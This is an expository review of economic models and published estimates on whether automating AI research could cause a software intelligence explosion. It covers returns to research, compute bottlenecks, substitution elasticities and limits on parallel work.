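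AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figure of about a third is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. A separate survey on the forum LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had seen a "big" jump. The survey assumes that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the rate 8%.

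| Event | Trend | Years of progress at once | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | First cable had failed within weeks |
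| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft range reached 1,600 miles |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory and a busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and massive spending |
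| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Range that far requires great speed |
| The ceramic superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

The causes in the last column are mostly Grace's, and she offers several of them tentatively. She points to a sharp rise in research spending only for nuclear weapons. More often, a technology that had been improving gradually became good enough to compete at a task it couldn't do before. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes kept getting faster while their range was too short, so when they managed the crossing, sixteen years of gradual gains appeared all at once in the record for crossing speed. Someone following aircraft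 range and speed separately could have anticipated the jump.

The size of some jumps also depends on which trend one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. It was also a commercial failure. Like the Paris Gun, it suggests that a record can stand for years because nobody has much reason to break it.

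Jumps were much more common in features such as size or height than in measures of how well a product does its main job. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. When many people are already trying to improve the thing that matters most, there may be fewer easy gains left for any one project. The survey's two AI trends were smooth by its standards. The playing strength of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won the main competition in 2012. Penicillin, which OSRD helped to mass-produce, caused no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked.

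Changes in the rate of progress may matter more to forecasters than the jumps themselves. Grace counts 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the changes were very large. The highest superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of the ceramic YBCO, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles an hour a year, and rose by 129 a year after a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956. A value of β estimated from the superconductors known in 1985 would have been badly wrong within two years, because the new ceramics were a different kind of material with most of their easy improvements still to come.

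## Returns to research in AI software

Governments decided how much effort went into wartime bombers and vaccines. In AI software, progress itself could increase the effort, because a developer whose AI systems do research gets more research done whenever those systems improve. The returns to research, r, would then determine whether progress speeds itself up. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with the stock of computing hardware fixed.

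### When progress sustains itself

Suppose AI does all of a developer's research, and the developer has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. The AI researchers then find a way to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run 2,000 of them. Each further improvement is harder to find. Under the law of motion, once the technology level has doubled, as it has here, the developer needs 2^(1/r) times as much research effort to keep progressing at the same rate. If r is 2, it needs about 1,414 researchers and has 2,000, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, it needs 4,000, so progress slows down. If r is 1, it needs exactly 2,000, so progress continues at the same rate.

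Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive this condition algebraically. If effort is proportional to the technology level, then E = kA for some constant k, and

speed of advance = c · (kA)^λ / A^β = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The speed rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

This threshold has no special meaning in fields where people do the research. Chips had an r of about 5, yet the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year. Better chips ran better design software, but doubling the transistors did not double the number of chip engineers.

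The condition also requires AI systems to do all the research. If people still do part of it, doubling the number of AI systems doing research less than doubles total effort. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on data and on computing power for experiments, and the limits on computing power could matter a great deal. Their analysis also requires effort to grow in proportion to A, which is exactly true only if A measures how efficiently a given AI system runs, and most estimates of r measure something else.

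Finally, λ and β have to keep their values under conditions that nobody has observed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI article, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that economists wrote the law of motion for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An AI workforce might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Even if r is above 1 at first, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of computation, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

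### Estimates from papers and staff

Most estimates of r for AI compare the growth of training efficiency with the growth of the research field. Training efficiency measures how little computation it takes to train a system to a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli (2026) collects the published figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Eth and Davidson (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, divided growth rates in several domains and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), also at Forethought, estimated an r of 1.2 from computer vision, in which software learns to interpret images.

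Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a proxy for research effort. They took the counts from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For language models, they counted papers that the database classed under natural language processing and deep learning. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they used the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues.

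| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. Even that interval is too narrow, as were the intervals for other software. The estimates also aren't independent, since two of the five concern computer vision, as does the earlier figure of 1.4 from Erdil and colleagues. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The chess program Stockfish, which has far better data, has a lower r of 0.83.

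Paper counts leave out most of the work inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after November 2022, while training efficiency for language models improved about threefold a year. In logarithms, these rates are 0.85 and 1.1, and dividing the second by the first gives an r of 1.3. Ho and Whitfill also count computing power as a research input, which lowers the figure. After a further correction for fixed hardware, all their estimates fall below 1.

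### How quickly the loop would accelerate

Chan and colleagues derive a timetable from these estimates. They average the central estimates for Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.39. The speed of advance then grows in proportion to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

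They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and so on. The speed has risen tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, the developer makes a year's worth of progress at the original pace in about five weeks.

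If the doublings continue to shorten at this rate, the whole infinite series takes about 19 months, so the technology level becomes infinite about two months after the speed has risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The law of motion must therefore fail before then, but the calculation can't show when.

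The timetable is very sensitive to r. In the table below, only λ changes, while β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling stays at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Speed after 17 months, compared with the start | Efficiency after 17 months, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 9.5 times | 320 times |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 1.3 times | 19 times |
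| 1 | the same | the same | 14 times |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 0.88 times | 12 times |
| 0.83 | 13% longer | 0.68 times | 10 times |

At an r of 0.95, progress slows gradually from the beginning, and its speed takes about ten years to halve. At 1.1, progress accelerates gradually. Its speed takes five years to rise tenfold, and by then efficiency would have grown about 8 billion-fold, which may well be beyond any physical limit. Whether r is above or below 1 determines where the loop eventually leads, but in the first year or two a value just above 1 is hard to distinguish from one just below it. A dramatic acceleration within that time requires an r well above 1 or some other source of extra effort.

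Chan and colleagues' timetable also depends on λ and β separately, because the speed grows with the difference between them. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months. With the chess program's λ of 0.39, it takes 56 months. This is a serious weakness, since Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill hope that the data can still be used to estimate the ratio of the exponents reasonably well, even though they can't be used to estimate each exponent, but the timetable depends on both.

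The time to reach a tenfold acceleration also depends on the starting pace. Ho and Whitfill's rate for language models, a threefold improvement each year, means that efficiency doubles every 7.6 months instead of every 4.5. At that starting pace, the tenfold acceleration takes 29 months. But if efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months, an r based on the slower rate is probably too low.

But the timetable leaves out the jump in effort when AI systems first take over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that took people up to eight hours. This implies the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if future expert-level systems need as much computing power to run as current ones. Allowing for a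 tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

Even at the low end, effort would therefore grow about a thousandfold. With a λ of 1.40, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times faster, and efficiency would double every 12 minutes. This is absurd, so a λ of 1.40 can't apply to such a large and sudden increase. With a λ of 0.39, progress would become about 15 times faster. That is more plausible, but this estimate of λ comes from a chess program whose developers never tried anything like a thousandfold increase. In practice, AI systems would probably take over research gradually, and by the time they had fully taken over, progress might already be much faster than it is now.

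### Efficiency and the share of tasks automated

Chan and colleagues' model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much they get done on those tasks per unit of computing power. A fixed number of people do the remaining tasks.

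A software intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI systems to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks ever faster, but people must still do the rest, and these slower tasks increasingly determine the overall pace. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Improving only capability lets AI systems take on more tasks, but the same computing power has to cover all of them, so each task gets less.

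In Tadepalli's model, a 1% rise in the technology level raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The two conditions are:

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is again that r is above 1, here applied to the cost of running AI researchers. In the other condition, σ describes how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. If σ is zero, extra work can't make up for the shortage at all. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of economic growth.

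The choice of σ strongly affects how much people hold research back, and nobody has measured σ for AI research. If AI systems can do half of all research tasks and have unlimited computing power, a σ of 0.61 limits research output to about six times what the human staff could achieve alone. If they can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. With a σ of zero, these limits would be two times and ten times.

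Tadepalli estimates each condition by dividing one growth rate by another. For efficiency, he combines four estimates into an average improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. If staff had grown a little more than 2.5-fold a year, the result would have been below 1.

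Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI systems can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software rather than more computing power.

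He converts the time horizon into a share of tasks based on how human working time divides between short and long tasks. He assumes a Pareto tail, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same proportion of the remaining work, which he estimates at 60%. The capability returns are then 3.45, well above 1. Even with a σ of zero, they would be about 1.35.

But the 60% figure rests on little data. Tadepalli fitted the tail to 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. AI research also includes projects that last months, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than AI research does and are scored automatically. If long projects make up a larger share of research than these tasks suggest, each doubling of the horizon automates less of the remaining work.

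To see how much the uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for the six inputs and calculated both returns for each set.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions met | | | 49% |

Only efficiency improved too slowly in 37% of the draws, only capability did in 7%, and both did in another 7%. Returns were lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of draws, so efficiency seems the more likely obstacle.

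Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the range for each input to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different percentage. The inputs also come from noisy records of past AI development, while the forecast is about a period when AI systems do far more of the work. The inputs cover different dates too, since staff growth is mostly measured from late 2022 but the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

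The model also has no limit on computing power for experiments, though such a limit would make an explosion less likely. If AI systems chose research directions better than any person could, the model would count this only as greater efficiency, which could underestimate its effect. And because the model always leaves some tasks to people, it can't describe what would happen after full automation. The 49% is therefore the share of one researcher's plausible inputs that meet this one model's condition for an explosion.

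The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs to measure. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Which kind of efficiency counts

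Economists could measure progress in chips by the number of transistors or by how narrow their parts were. The choice of measure is more limited for a feedback loop, because the condition r > 1 applies only if doubling the measured technology level also doubles research effort. Inference efficiency meets this requirement. It doubles when a system needs half as much computing power to run at the same level of performance, and the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers.

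But most estimates of r use training efficiency. When this doubles, a developer can train a more capable system with the same chips, but it can't necessarily run more copies. The usual condition then holds only if the gain in capability is worth twice as many researchers. More generally, Ho and Whitfill let effort grow in proportion to A^c. Putting this into the law of motion gives

speed of advance ∝ A^(cλ−β)

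so progress accelerates only if c × r is above 1. With their computer vision estimate of 1.26, c must be above 0.79. With their language model estimate of 1.89, it need only be above 0.53.

There is very little evidence about c. It could be greater than 1, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one brilliant researcher can. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. But they add that intelligence may have improved much more slowly than training efficiency, and measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

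Tadepalli's main efficiency estimate avoids this problem because it is based on inference. It comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that better algorithms reduced the cost 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that training efficiency improved at a similar rate, about 2.7-fold a year. This similarity makes the choice of measure less of a concern, but the inference estimate covers a small set of freely downloadable models over less than two years.

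Some published price falls are much larger, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. They partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model takes less computing power to run, but the developer has to use more on training. If the total stock of hardware is fixed, that extra training leaves fewer chips for running models, which offsets some of the saving.

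Most estimates count only improvements to pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They leave out later training and better software for using tools, both of which can make a model a much better researcher. Ho and Whitfill also assume a constant rate of progress, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped it up. Accounting for these factors would probably raise r.

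### Whose research produced the gains

Deciding which researchers to count is as hard for AI as it was for chips. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a neural network's layers. This idea owes much to work in computer vision, which a count of papers on language would leave out. Similarly, counting only OpenAI's staff would omit the university research that OpenAI draws on.

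Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort in AI companies, so including it would raise r. The increase could be large. In Tadepalli's figures, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year, while staff at leading developers grew 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the same efficiency growth by the slower rate would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4.

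The higher figure isn't necessarily better. Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because it's unclear whether they work at the scale of the largest models. A broad count also includes many people whose work has nothing to do with language models. If outside research does matter, a developer that automates its own work initially controls only part of the effort behind its progress. Doubling its AI workforce would then less than double the relevant effort, at least until that workforce was much larger than the rest of the field.

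### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates of r assume that software progress doesn't depend on having more hardware, but past software improvements came while developers were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for training. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, help much more in big training runs than in small ones.

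Suppose a new design halves the computation needed for a small training run but reduces it 20-fold for a very large one. If a developer adopts the design and then expands its training runs over several years, its efficiency gain over the old design grows from 2-fold to 20-fold without any new ideas. An economist who attributes the whole gain to research will overestimate r.

Gundlach and colleagues investigated how much efficiency gains depend on scale in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). As Tadepalli reports, they retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, while scale-independent changes contributed only a factor of about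 2.6, or less than 10% a year.

If only those scale-independent gains counted, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, and no feedback loop could sustain itself. He averages four rates of efficiency progress and gives the scale-independent one, a logarithmic rate of 0.09 a year, a weight of one sixth. But his simulation draws from a single range around the average, 0.42 to 2.02 a year, so it almost never uses a rate as low as 0.09. If it did, explosions would occur in fewer than 49% of the draws, though how many fewer would depend on the weight given to that rate.

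But an r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic. A developer whose hardware stock was fixed would still have a lot of hardware, so it could immediately benefit from a new design that works best at that scale. It would lose only the extra gains that used to come from expanding its training runs. To estimate r for this situation, researchers would need to know how much each innovation improved efficiency at the scale available when developers adopted it, and how much the benefit grew afterwards. A total for 2012 to 2023 doesn't separate the two.

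Large-scale improvements may also be harder to discover without more hardware. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that improve capabilities most at scale also take the most computing power to find and test. A developer with millions of AI researchers could therefore still be unable to run enough experiments to find these algorithms.

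## Compute, serial steps and the limits of adding researchers

Economists usually estimate the returns to research, r, from periods when all the inputs to research were growing. The R&D budgets behind many of these estimates cover equipment as well as salaries. At OpenAI, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year after November 2022, even faster than its staff. An r estimated from such data describes how far a technology advances when researchers and their equipment increase together.

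If a developer automated its research without adding chips, it would have more researchers but no more computing power. Going from 2,000 human researchers to 2 million AI ones would leave each with at most a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which the developer would have to take from experiments, training or paying customers.

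In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list five inputs that could hold such a developer back: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. They also point out that feedback can weaken as one input outgrows the others. Progress might then accelerate for a while before slowing down, even if r started above 1.

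Some forecasts treat computing power as the main research input. In the model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of AI systems' time horizon. When the model also counts human labour as a research input, time horizon growth still falls by about 45%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from an observed slowdown.

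### Can thinking replace experiments?

A shortage of computing power matters less if researchers can make up for it by thinking harder. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how a cost-minimizing firm changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to that of researchers. If σ is 2, the firm will use four times as much computing power per researcher. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much, leaving the split of its budget unchanged. If σ is 0, the ratio won't change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power.

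The same number determines how much extra researchers can achieve when computing power is fixed. The table shows total research effort relative to its starting level, for a developer that initially splits its research budget equally between researchers and computing power.

| Researchers, with computing power fixed | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
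| 100 times as many | 30 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 times as many | 266 | 32 | just under 2 | 1 |

Effort rises without limit as the developer adds researchers if σ is 1 or more, but it has a ceiling if σ is below 1. Here, the ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to a developer whose AI systems do all the thinking. If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the standard analysis. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research budget must be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could make ever faster progress without any AI.

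They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Comparing the two changes gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers and computing power look like good substitutes.

However, a laboratory that trains ever larger models may also need ever larger experiments. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of a fixed size costs a tenth as much, but an experiment a tenth the size of the largest run costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore measures computing power by how many near-frontier experiments it can run. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the laboratories kept paying for them. The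 estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the test of the second version, because it means the number of frontier experiments never changes. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect. The head counts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

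The first version is less robust than it seems. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold that separates substitutes from complements. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all their checks, but in this model a σ of 0.89 would rule out an explosion unless β were negative. In the second version, σ stays near or below zero in every check, but the data are worse. The study is therefore weak evidence about the value of σ, though it shows how much the result depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs.

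### The returns with a fixed stock of chips

Ho and Whitfill's simpler correction assumes that σ is 1. They treat research effort at OpenAI as a combination of staff and computing power, each weighted by its share of the research budget. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which puts computing power's share at 59%. That share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a broader range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill take the average, roughly two thirds.

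Their growth rates, in natural logarithms, are 1.3 a year for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for training efficiency. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the weighted growth of the two inputs gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Counting staff alone gave an r of 1.3. The lower figure includes computing power, which grew faster, so the estimated progress per unit of research effort is smaller.

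It still describes a developer that can expand both inputs. If K is computing power and L is labour, effort is K^(2/3) · L^(1/3). With K fixed and L growing in proportion to the technology level A, the law of motion becomes

speed of advance ∝ A^(λ/3 − β)

Progress now accelerates only if λ/3 is greater than β, so r must be above 3. Equivalently, one can divide every estimate of r by three and keep the threshold at 1.

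| Measure of research effort | r when all inputs grow | r when computing power is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |

The central estimates stay below 1 even with a different budget share. With the lowest share, 59%, the language model figure rises only to 0.77. Of the 90% ranges for the paper-based estimates, only the one for language models still reaches 1, with an upper end of 1.07.

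Dividing by three may be too large a correction if AI companies wanted to hire more good researchers than they could find. They would then have spent less on labour than its usefulness justified, and its true weight would be more than a third. The choice of σ matters more. If researchers and computing power are good substitutes, the developer's long-run returns need no correction, but if σ is near zero, dividing by three corrects far too little.

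### Getting more from the same chips

Better software can reduce the computing power needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, it may also halve the amount needed to test the next idea on a model of that kind. The same chips could then support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. With both inputs doubled, Ho and Whitfill's correction would disappear, and the threshold would again be an r of 1. All three of their paper-based estimates are above that threshold, and the estimate from OpenAI's budget is just below it.

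Partial savings would help less. If each doubling of the number of AI researchers let the same chips run only 1.41 times as many experiments, each r should be multiplied by two thirds instead of one third. That leaves the language model estimate at 1.26 and the others below 1.

One problem with this argument is that a developer can use efficiency gains either to run its experiments with less compute or to train more capable models. Whitfill and Wu note that if it always trains the best model it can, better algorithms improve its experiments and its largest training runs in the same proportion, so it can run no more experiments near the frontier than before. It could instead stop at one level of capability and keep reducing the compute that models of that level need. Its AI workforce would then grow rapidly but wouldn't become more intelligent, at least until the developer used it to train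 a better model.

Developers can also learn about large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-size result accurately, the computing power for one full-size experiment is enough to run a thousand tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. To sustain an acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and might learn to do so more accurately, but call the evidence on computing power mixed. Small tests help least with ideas that work only at large scale, and such ideas have contributed much of past progress.

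Choosing experiments better also saves computing power. If only one experiment in twenty is informative, perfect foresight would make a laboratory's chips twenty times as productive. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But once a laboratory has stopped running useless experiments, better judgement can help only by finding more informative ones.

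Ho and Whitfill suggest testing these possibilities directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Such a trial would vary computing power while holding labour constant, which almost never happens in the historical record. Running it at the scale of the largest models would be expensive, so only a few companies could do it.

### Tasks that AI can't speed up

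Parts of research other than experiments might also stay slow. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. In its main example, the tasks combine like steps done one after another, so making one step very fast saves at most the time that step used to take. This corresponds to a σ of 0.5 between tasks.

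Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and can't do the others at all. If s is the share of the research budget that currently goes to those other tasks, then in this example

greatest possible speed-up = 1/s²

One factor of 1/s arises because the tasks AI performs no longer take any time, and the other because they no longer cost anything, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks.

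Labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries, so if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research, and people still did the rest, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. If AI could improve only half of what machines do, because telescopes and particle accelerators stayed as they are, the speedup would be 1.44-fold. Progress could speed up much more if machines also took over human tasks, by up to 4-fold if they took over a quarter of them, 9-fold for half and 225-fold for 90%.

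Jones expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research only partly fits this description, because much of it is coding but its experiments are expensive. Suppose research compute takes two thirds of the budget, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and AI researchers become free and unlimited in number. If experiments don't get cheaper or more informative, Jones's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 2.25-fold. If the developer also can't spend the savings on more chips, the maximum is 1.5-fold.

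These limits depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones, and the direct evidence comes from human researchers. Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied how individuals' contributions combine in research teams across hundreds of fields, and found that the median field is close to the example above. Tasks that machines perform may combine differently. Jones adds that computers have made some research calculations, including economists' regressions, enormously faster without a comparable acceleration in economics. This is good evidence that speeding up one task isn't enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if nearly all tasks sped up together.

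Economists who build such bottlenecks into models of the whole economy disagree about the result. Charles Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the history of automation and find that growth accelerates very slowly, because the tasks people still perform limit output even after most tasks are automated. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

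Benjamin Jones's formula shows how both results are possible. Automating 99% of human tasks instead of 90% raises the limit from 225-fold to 22,500-fold, so the result depends largely on how quickly the last few tasks are automated. Tadepalli's condition on capability describes the same relationship between automation and the remaining human work.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Progress might have a maximum speed even with full automation and plentiful experiments, but the law of motion doesn't include one. It makes speed proportional to E^λ, so for any λ above zero, however low, enough researchers could produce any speed. With the chess program's λ of 0.39, progress would be ten times as fast with about 370 times as many researchers, and a hundred times as fast with about 130,000 times as many.

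Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify an improvement, put it into practice and test it, and the next improvement may depend on the result.

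He therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. For the factory, this could be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. For an AI developer, it includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In a simplified form, Trammell's proposal is

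effective research effort = the smaller of E and P

where P is the largest amount of effort that current parallelization technology can use. Once E exceeds P, additional researchers achieve nothing until P rises, and raising P itself takes research.

What happens after automation then depends on how fast P improves:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard analysis still applies.
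- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising.

Even the last case could bring a large speedup. Suppose software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, and automation lets it double every month, the fastest that parallel work allows. Efficiency would then grow about 4,000-fold in a year instead of 6-fold, although progress would not accelerate further. If each doubling also improved the tools enough to make the next one 10% shorter, progress would accelerate explosively.

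Trammell gives two reasons why AI research would run into such a ceiling. First, some steps in training runs and other experiments need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once without making each one proportionally shorter. Second, researchers in large groups have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. A developer couldn't avoid these limits by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the device that stored them.

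AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to substantially raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but only as a one-time gain. Identical researchers tend to share blind spots, though developers might eventually train them to think more differently from one another than people do. Automation could also speed up research in other ways, above all by making each AI researcher more intelligent, so progress could continue even after adding researchers stops helping.

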